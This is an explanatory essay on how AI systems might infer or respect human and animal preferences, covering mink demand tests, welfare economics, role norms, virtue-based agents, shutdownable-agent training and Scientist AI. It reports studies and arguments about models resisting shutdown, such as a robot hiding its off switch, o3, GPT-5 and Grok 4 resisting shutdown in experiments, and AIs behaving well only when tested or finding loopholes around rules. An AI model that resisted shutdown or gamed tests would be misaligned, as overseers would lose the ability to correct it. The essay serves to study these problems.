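Researchers measure this by elasticity, the slope of a graph of visits against the effort each visit takes, with both on logarithmic scales. If visits fall from 100 to 90 when the effort doubles, the elasticity is log(0.9)/log(2) = −0.15, which suggests a necessity. If they fall to 40, it is −1.3, which suggests a luxury.

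Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, used this method to find out what mink miss in captivity. Wild mink live near water and hunt in it, but farms keep them in wire cages without a pool. The researchers gave eight male and eight female mink each an ordinary farm cage connected to seven compartments:

- a pool about 1.5 m long, filled with 20 cm of water
- a raised platform at the top of a 2 m tunnel
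- unfamiliar objects such as traffic cones, which changed daily
- a second nest made of hay
- toys such as tennis balls
- a plastic tunnel
- nothing, to check whether the mink simply wanted more space.

A mink had to push through a weighted door to enter a compartment. The researchers kept each weight in place for seven days and put food in a separate compartment for comparison. The mink pushed an average maximum of about 2,060 g for food and 2,000 g for the pool, but only about 1,300 g for the toys or the tunnel. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* gives these figures and reports weights of up to 3 kg. The researchers' own manuscript, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, mentions weights only up to 1.25 kg, so the exact maximum weights are uncertain. Both accounts rank the pool above the other enrichments.

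Mason and colleagues then shut 14 of the mink out of one compartment at a time for 24 hours and measured the stress hormone cortisol in their urine. Cortisol rose by 50% without food and by 34% without the pool, but did not rise without the second nest or the empty compartment. In the manuscript, they describe the difference between food and pool as not significant, though their statistic (t = 2.47) would normally count as significant for 14 animals. Over seventy generations of farm breeding had not removed the mink's interest in water.

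### What a price leaves out

When an animal has to work harder to reach something, its response can be hard to interpret because it may also change how it uses each visit. If a mink makes 20 two-minute visits to water when the door is light and 10 four-minute visits when it is heavy, its visits have halved but its time in the water hasn't changed. Experimenters can avoid this by fixing the amount the animal gets each time. The mice in *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand* always got ten seconds of drinking, however hard they had to work for it. In a later experiment, mink pressed a lever to get two minutes with either water or a running wheel, and they worked equally hard for both. Access to one did not reduce their demand for the other.

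Time spent is an even worse guide to value. In one study, young female mink filmed for 24 hours in enclosures with water swam for an average of about two minutes, and males for less than one. An AI that judged by time would conclude that mink hardly care about swimming. Mink also differ greatly from one another, so an AI that served the average mink might serve few actual mink. In another study, 11 females, chosen to include keen swimmers and apparent non-swimmers, made between 0 and 177 swims in a day.

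The mink in demand tests have also tried the pool. Vinke, Hansen and colleagues concluded in *To swim or not to swim* that mink don't need to swim, but that swimming creates its own incentive. If so, a mink that has never swum may not miss it. Studies comparing mink with and without swimming water give this view mixed support. Some found no difference in repetitive pacing or other signs of stress, while others found fewer of these signs in mink with swimming water.

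Kornum, Röcklinsberg and Gjerris (2017), in *The concept of behavioural needs in contemporary fur science*, reply that the usual definition of a need is too narrow because it requires the urge to come mainly from inside the animal and build up over time. Even a well-fed pig will start eating when it sees other pigs eat. They favour giving mink the benefit of the doubt. European food-safety advisers also list access to open water among the features that could improve mink cages.

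According to Kornum and colleagues, researchers disagree partly because they have different ideas of welfare. Some judge it by health and breeding, others by how the animal feels, and others by whether it can live naturally. Farmed mink that grow well but cannot swim may meet the first standard and fail the third. Researchers cannot choose between these standards by experiment, so the standards are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Demand tests also rest on such an assumption. Mason and colleagues justify theirs by the role of pleasure in choice, but what an animal works for can differ from what it enjoys.

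How hard an animal works to get or avoid something also can't reflect effects it doesn't understand. A cat will push hard to avoid a trip to the vet because it doesn't know that the injection will protect it. This measure also compares two things for a single animal, so an AI can't use it to decide how to divide its help between a cat and a mouse. Anima International, an animal-welfare organisation, cites an estimate that a pig's capacity for pleasure and suffering is between 0.005 and 1.031 times a human's. Because the uncertainty is so large, the organisation suggests looking for the smallest set of general values that would make an AI treat animals well, and leaving some of the harder comparisons to more capable systems.

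### Is there a rational agent inside?

Economists have a similar dispute about people. They usually judge a policy by whether it gives people what they would choose, but this gives no answer when the same person's choices conflict. In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a standard based only on choices, with no theory of what people really want. Under this standard, one option is better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

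This standard does not rank studying against the party for the student, who chooses studying on Monday and the party on Friday. It also does not rank *a* against *b* for the shopper who looks only at the first and last items in a catalogue, since the shopper takes *a* over *b* in one catalogue and *b* over *a* in another. To rank more options, Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to discard choices in which the person misunderstood the options, as when an American in London looks the wrong way and steps in front of a car. We could similarly discard the purchase of *b*, because the shopper never saw that *a* was in the catalogue. In the remaining choices, the shopper takes *a* over *b*.

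Discarding mistaken choices works well when the mistake is about a plain fact. Many economists go further and try to infer what someone would choose with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control. In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this approach as "preference purification". They argued that it treats a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that causes errors, so correcting the errors would reveal consistent preferences. They found no good reason to believe this inner agent exists.

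Suppose a customer in a cafeteria takes cake when it is at the front and fruit when it is at the front. The customer knows everything about both and reasons perfectly, but feels more drawn to whichever is more prominent. It is hard to say which choice is the mistake. If neither is, removing mistakes won't produce a single preference between cake and fruit, and an AI that reported one would have invented it.

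The critique applies mainly to the step of discarding choices, and less to Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule, which can leave cake and fruit unranked. It also doesn't show that people never make mistakes. The American in London wants to stay alive, and an AI could know this and pull them back from the road without a theory of their inner self. Problems arise when a designer treats every inconsistency as if it were a false belief like the American's about traffic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that people often construct preferences from their reasons and values when they have to choose, rather than consulting preferences they already have. They therefore propose aligning AI with something other than preferences.

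The cat on the threshold may also have no settled preference between inside and outside. Its owner can serve it without finding out by installing a cat flap, since going out now doesn't stop the cat from coming back in later. Neutering is permanent, so the owner has to decide whether to do it, even though the cat's behaviour doesn't clearly show what it wants.

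## Which AI designs have been drawn from this, and do they hold up?

If a person has no settled preference between two options, an assistant can't help by working out which one they prefer and acting on that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that designers should align AI systems with the standards of a social role instead. Other researchers propose giving AI systems virtues, a model of human feeling, deliberately incomplete preferences or no goals.

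### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to judge AI systems by the standards of their role, as we usually judge accountants. An accountant who helps a client hide income may satisfy the client's preferences and still be a bad accountant. A system with a narrow job would follow standards specific to that job, and a general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in a system would help negotiate its standards. The result would be many AI systems with different standards, rather than one powerful system that tries to satisfy humanity's combined preferences.

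The norms of an assistant's role can settle what it should do when its user's preferences don't. Suppose a smoker keeps buying cigarettes but also keeps asking for help to quit. An assistant designed to match the user's preferences has to decide whether the smoker really wants to smoke. It could instead follow a norm for good assistants, such as keeping to any plan the user made in advance until the user cancels it with a day's notice. This norm may be a bad one, but people can discuss and change it without first agreeing on what smokers really want.

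Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest building tools whose preferences are coherent only locally. For example, a system could rank translations by accuracy and train journeys by price without ranking a better translation against a cheaper journey. No single utility function would represent these preferences, yet the system could do both jobs well.

Guide dogs show that a role can work even when dog and handler rank outcomes differently. But schools have to train each dog for the role, and many dogs fail. Similarly, a developer who has written down what a good assistant does still has to build a system that does it. If engineers reward a system for answers that look like a good assistant's, it may learn to impress the people who rate it.

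People also disagree about what a good assistant does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people with different values can still agree on standards for a particular role. Parents of different religions may agree, for instance, that a maths teacher shouldn't try to convert the class. They also criticise current training methods for treating a rater's judgement about one norm as if it were an overall preference, so it might help to ask raters narrower questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues address whose standards to use, but not how to make a system keep to them. They offer a research agenda and do not test whether a system trained on role norms behaves better than one trained on preferences.

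### Practices and virtues

The 2026 Gradient essay *After Orthogonality* argues that rational people don't have final goals and that rational AI systems shouldn't either. Its title refers to the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an AI's level of intelligence doesn't determine its goals. According to the essay, people take part in practices, such as mathematics or friendship, that have their own standards of excellence. The mathematician Terence Tao has observed that good mathematics tends to lead to more good mathematics. A mathematician can therefore promote the subject by doing excellent work, without having to bribe or threaten colleagues.

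The essay extends this idea to virtues with the formula "promote *x* *x*-ingly". An honest agent, for example, promotes honesty by honest means. Under the essay's rule for choosing, each action gets one score for how honest it is and another for how honest the agent's later actions will be as a result. Both scores have an upper limit, and the limit for later actions is lower (for example, 3 instead of 10).

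| Action | Honesty of the action | Honesty of later actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to gain control of a fact-checking service | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Give a complete and honest answer | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Give a shorter honest answer, and report a fault that leads the agent to make false claims | 8.5 | 2.5 | 11 |

The agent accepts a slightly less complete answer now because this makes it much more honest later. But it won't tell the lie, because no amount of future honesty is worth more than 3. An agent that maximised its lifetime honesty without such a limit would lie whenever one lie prevented enough others. According to the essay, some utility function could describe the virtuous agent, but it would be an unnatural one that mixes actions with outcomes.

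According to the essay, virtues of this kind are likely to survive further training because reward strengthens whatever led to a success. An honest action that succeeds therefore strengthens honesty. By contrast, a government that uses secret police to promote democracy gives them more money and power, and they may eventually take over. Research on people gives the idea some support. In George Ainslie's theory, someone who treats each choice as a test of a personal rule can keep to the rule even when comparing the options afresh would favour the temptation.

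The essay itself raises a serious difficulty, which is that practices have unclear boundaries. An AI mathematician is doing mathematics when it writes a proof, and probably when it searches for papers, but less clearly when it takes over the world's computers to find proofs faster. Most practices also depend on other work for money and equipment, and this work can harm outsiders. In the essay's example, an AI marriage counsellor serving a couple on Mars strips the Earth for computing power to counsel them better.

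In reply, the essay appeals to virtues such as kindness and respect, which apply whatever the agent is doing. An AI that respected other people would not seize their computers to do mathematics. But the design's safety then depends on whether the AI has learned these virtues correctly. *iVAIS outer and inner alignment*, a post about a project to build a virtuous AI, points out that language models already understand ordinary concepts such as honesty and compassion, so designers don't have to construct them. However, an agent can understand honesty without being honest, as a swindler does.

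A commenter on The Gradient's *The reasonable effectiveness of virtue* objected that the proposal forces human norms on machines while warning against governing a practice by outside standards. The commenter concluded that human virtues may still be the best substitute available, since we can't wait to find out what a machine's own virtues would be. *After Orthogonality* ends by listing conditions that a training method would have to meet, but reports no experiment.

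### Feeling as a guide

Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, want AI systems to model how people's feelings arise, including the bodily states behind them. They start from taxis, the movement of a simple animal towards things it needs and away from things that harm it. They propose that as brains evolved, the same mechanism began to steer animals through their internal states, such as hunger and warmth. Positive and negative feelings would then guide the animal like slopes in a landscape.

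Their main example is the roundworm *C. elegans*. Some of its sensory cells respond to relative changes in the concentration of a substance:

signal = rate of change of log(concentration)

If the concentration rises from 10 to 11 units in one second, the signal is log(11/10), or about 0.095. A rise from 100 to 110 gives the same signal. The worm can move towards food by continuing in directions that give a positive signal, without a map or an estimate of how much food it will find. In the model, the worm's bodily needs also determine how strongly each substance attracts it.

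This could help with serving people, which is hard partly because their behaviour depends on both what they value and what they believe. Sennesh and Ramstead point out that someone with a racing heart may interpret it as romantic attraction or as the effect of exercise, and value it differently in each case. They chose the worm because it seems to respond to present stimuli rather than to predictions, so an observer can infer what attracts it without working out its beliefs. The salt-starved rats support the idea that bodily needs shape attraction.

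An AI with a model of someone's feelings would still have to choose which feelings to serve. The student who goes to a party before an exam feels excitement on Friday and regret on Monday, and both feelings are real. Wanting and liking can also conflict, as they do in addiction. Sennesh and Ramstead hope that knowing how feelings arise will rule out some of the odd explanations that fit a person's behaviour. This seems plausible, but an AI would still need a normative assumption about whether Friday's excitement or Monday's regret matters more. Sennesh and Ramstead also describe a simulated environment in which researchers could compare models of taxis, but they leave building it to future work.

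Steven Byrnes would use affect differently, by building social drives into the AI itself. A fixed component might detect when the system predicts that a plan will make someone suffer, and make that plan unattractive, just as an innate circuit may make the thought of salt attractive to a rat that needs it. But designers would first need a reliable signal of suffering. An agent that finds the thought of suffering unpleasant could also respond by thinking about something else, as people do when they turn off distressing news.

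Copying human drives also has risks. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI with superhuman abilities could be dangerous even if its self-preservation instincts and moral flaws were no worse than an ordinary person's. A designer could try to include compassion and leave out self-preservation, but human drives evolved together, and the rat experiment doesn't show whether compassion would work properly without the others.

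### A missing preference about shutdown

An agent can usually achieve more while it is running, so almost any goal may give it a reason to resist being switched off. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes to avoid this by training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is the full sequence of events up to shutdown. A delivery robot trained this way would prefer six deliveries in an hour to five, but would have no preference between five deliveries in an hour and fifty in a day.

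Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains an earlier theorem by Thornley that motivates this design. Under several assumptions about how an agent chooses, it will try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what happens when the button isn't pressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what happens afterwards. We therefore want an agent that prefers neither, even when staying on brings a small extra reward. This requires a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, rather than indifference.

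Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, an agent with these gaps maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. Suppose the delivery robot can either leave its off switch alone or spend time hiding it.

| | Deliveries if it stops at noon | Deliveries if it runs until evening | Chance that it runs until evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 4 | 10 | 50% |
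| Hide the switch | 3 | 9 | 90% |

A robot that maximised its expected number of deliveries would hide the switch, because 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4 is more than 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. Thornley's robot ignores the last column. It leaves the switch alone because it then makes one more delivery, whether it stops at noon or in the evening. This reasoning works only because hiding the switch takes time away from deliveries. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, an earlier paper on the idea, accordingly claims that such an agent won't spend resources to resist shutdown. If resisting used no time or other resources, the robot would have no reason to choose either way.

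To train such agents, researchers reduce the reward for repeatedly choosing the same trajectory length. In a simplified version, an agent earns a reward of 1 for collecting all the coins available in a game of the length it chose, multiplied by 0.9 for each earlier game of that length. After three short games and one long one, another short game would earn 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 and another long one 0.9. An agent that can't remember its earlier games can keep the lengths balanced only by choosing between them at random.

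Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applied this method to agents in simple grid games and to language models. They measured how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths with the formula

neutrality = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability of each length. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They also measured usefulness, the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of the game. On their test games, the agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than agents with standard training, depending on the learning algorithm.

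In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have about eight billion weights each. They then tested the models on a new kind of problem, in which a model could give something up to influence when it was shut down. They report that training cut the average probability of choosing to do so by about half, from 62% to 30% in the Qwen model and from 42% to 23% in the Llama model. Before training, giving something up was the most likely answer on more than half of the prompts, and afterwards on 1% or fewer. The trained Qwen model would therefore almost never make this choice if it always gave its most likely answer, but would still make it about 30% of the time if it sampled answers according to their probabilities, as language models often do.

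One version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests the new training method on four language models and compares it with fine-tuning on a conventional reward. The share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower with the new method, and 17 to 27 points lower in a follow-up test where influencing shutdown brought little benefit. The training therefore has some effect on new kinds of problems. But the models were far from neutral in the sense that Thornley's proof requires, and an agent that resists shutdown less often could still do so when it matters most.

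Thorstad objects that the design makes agents much less effective. He compares the agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail, but forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. The agent likewise does its best within each trajectory length but ignores the benefits of choosing a better length.

Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game or press a button to extend the game and collect 100. An ordinary agent would extend the game every time. A neutral agent would do so half the time and collect 50.5 coins on average. It would still have a perfect usefulness score, because it collects every coin available in each length of game. We can make its loss as large as we like by adding coins to the longer game. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

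One reply is that the loss arises only when an agent can influence its own shutdown, which is exactly when we don't want it to pursue every possible gain. In normal use, people could let the agent run for as long as a task requires. But the loss would be much greater if a flat battery or a collision also counted as the end of a trajectory, because a robot would then have little reason to recharge or avoid lorries. Designers would have to teach it to distinguish an accident from a person's decision to switch it off.

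Thorstad also questions whether we need such an unusual agent. His dog would prefer to keep something disgusting in its mouth, but drops it when he asks. An AI that cares about what people want could likewise prefer to continue working until someone asks it to stop. The request would also be evidence that continuing might cause harm. Whether the AI would then stop depends on how much it cares and whether it believes the warning. Thorstad argues that defenders of the shutdown problem haven't shown that it would neither care enough nor believe the warning.

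Experiments give mixed evidence about how well current systems respond to such requests. Thorstad discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues, who warned thirteen models that a shutdown would interrupt their work on maths problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told them to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. These models are now more than a year old and the task was harmless, so we can infer little from the results about a more capable agent with much more to gain by staying on.

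### Understanding without acting

Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals. One part would produce theories to explain its data, and another would use these theories to answer questions. It would give its answers as probabilities and not act on them. People could, for example, use it to develop treatments for disease by asking which experiment would best distinguish between two theories.

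A Scientist AI could also check the actions of other AI systems. Suppose an agent is about to run a command to free up disk space, and the Scientist AI estimates a 2% chance that the command will delete customer records. If the owner tolerates a risk of only 0.1%, the system blocks the command.

Even a system that only answers questions can influence the world. If it predicts that a candidate will lose an election, the prediction may discourage the candidate's supporters from voting. A system rewarded for accurate predictions might therefore learn to make self-fulfilling ones. Bengio and colleagues propose training the system on an objective that doesn't depend on its effects in the real world. They also propose asking it what would happen in an imagined world where it didn't exist or its answers had no effect.

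Animal experiments support the distinction between knowing and wanting. In a devaluation test, a rat still knows that a lever produces food after the food has lost its value. An engineer might therefore build a system that has knowledge of the world but attaches no value to outcomes. However, planning can emerge without anyone designing it, as it did in a network that learned to push boxes in Sokoban. Bengio and colleagues propose safeguards meant to prevent this. They expect the right training objective to have a single best solution, which the system would get closer to with more computing power.

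The harder problem is that other people can easily turn good predictions into actions. Someone could ask a Scientist AI which of ten actions would most increase a company's profits, carry out the best one and then ask again. A simple program could repeat this all day. Bengio and colleagues can reply that the program could also ask about harm before each action. But the program would then be an agent whose safety depended on how accurate the answers about harm were.

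This requirement is hard to meet if the agent searches for plans that pass the check. Suppose the Scientist AI fails to recognise one dangerous plan in a thousand. If its mistakes are independent, an agent that proposes a thousand dangerous plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Bengio and colleagues also doubt that anyone can state the difference between right and wrong behaviour precisely, so the owner would have to decide what counts as harm. Their paper is a research plan and does not report on a working Scientist AI.

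### The pull of results

All of these designs restrict what an AI does to get results, so a competitor without the restrictions may seem to perform better. An accountant that bends the rules may attract more clients. A company whose agents have to wait for a safety check may lose business to a rival that has removed it. An agent trained to collect as many coins as possible will learn to extend its games. Further training on results could gradually undo even a safe design.

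*After Orthogonality* answers this most directly, suggesting that virtue and effectiveness can grow together. A kind manager, for example, can learn many ways to manage better without becoming less kind. This is probably true of many jobs, but a virtue can also make someone less effective. If buyers can't tell an honest seller from a dishonest one, the dishonest seller may make more money, and training both on their profits would then favour dishonesty. Rules that bind every firm could reduce this pressure, since a firm wouldn't lose clients to its rivals by following them.

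In the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith agrees that people will want AI systems that can pursue results over several years. But he distinguishes an agent that cares about those results from one that pursues them because it is following instructions. An instruction-following AI could work to increase a company's profits for a year and stop when its instructions changed. Carlsmith also sees little commercial demand for an AI that wants to shape the distant future of the universe.

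He thinks the coherence requirement adds little to the pressure. An agent that refuses to lie now, even if refusing will lead it to tell five lies later, may not maximise any single utility function over time. It might lose something through this inconsistency, but the size of the loss matters. People who want to succeed usually gain more from exercise or a public speaking class than from making their preferences consistent.

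Carlsmith takes seriously the conflict between a long-term goal and the rules that limit how an AI pursues it. An AI that is forbidden to lie might instead mislead people with true statements. Alignment researchers call this the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbour, because the agent finds the permitted route closest to the forbidden one.

The strength of a rule is also hard to get right. If an AI gives honesty a weight of 10, it will be honest when a lie would bring a benefit worth 5, but it will lie when the benefit is worth 1,000. If honesty has unlimited weight, the AI may refuse to answer any question, because any answer has some chance of misleading someone. Carlsmith prefers a limited weight, so people would also have to restrict how much the AI could gain by breaking the rule.

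### Strange motives in unfamiliar situations

A design that withstands this pressure could still fail in a situation its training didn't cover. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods give AI systems a messy set of strange drives, which produce good behaviour in training but would lead a more powerful system to catastrophe. Carlsmith thinks AI motives may well be strange, but that they could be safe without resembling human ones.

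He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty". Schmonesty agrees with honesty in every case that arose in training, but differs in some others. The second AI is less predictable, but it is dangerous only if the differences arise where they could do serious harm. People's ideas of honesty also differ slightly. If we trust Sally to be honest in an unusual situation, we needn't assume that Bob will lie just because he would disagree with her about some far-fetched examples.

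Carlsmith compares refusing to seize power to recognising a cat, since the AI only has to recognise such actions and reject them. An image classifier makes mistakes that no person would make, but it can still identify most new photographs of cats correctly. Its errors cause more trouble if we use it to search for the most cat-like image possible, because the search will favour images that the classifier wrongly rates highly. He compares an AI that tried to create the best possible future to this kind of search.

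This is a good reason to prefer agents that refuse certain actions over agents that maximise a slightly wrong utility function. It is less reassuring if the agent also pursues a difficult goal, because its search for a way to reach that goal may find the cases that its idea of honesty gets wrong. The nearest unblocked neighbour problem is an example.

How often such failures occur depends on how training affects behaviour in new situations. Krakovna and Kramar, whose argument Thorstad examines, assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training. They take any such function that favours shutdown in a new situation and swap the rewards that it gives to shutdown and to a state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent cares enough about later rewards, the new function favours staying on. The chance that the agent will accept shutdown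 is then at most one half, and it approaches zero as the number of such states grows.

Thorstad replies that real networks don't learn this way. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, because it has learned something about theft. This is a fair criticism of the assumption, but a network can also learn the wrong feature, as the CoinRun network did.

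Cullen and colleagues' shutdown problems were a small test of how well their language models could apply what they had learned to a new sort of choice. A similar test for a role-based assistant could change the user, the task and the potential profit while keeping the relevant norm the same. A test of a Scientist AI could check whether its answers changed when those answers would affect the events it was predicting.

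Carlsmith would make an AI more capable only while it had no opportunity to do serious harm, and test it thoroughly before giving it more freedom. This would avoid training one agent and then relying on a much more intelligent one. But such tests are less informative if an AI behaves well only because it knows people are testing it, a possibility that makes Carlsmith very worried. He also considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to stop AI systems more intelligent than people from seizing power. He hopes instead that less capable systems will follow instructions well enough to help researchers find a safer way to build more capable ones.
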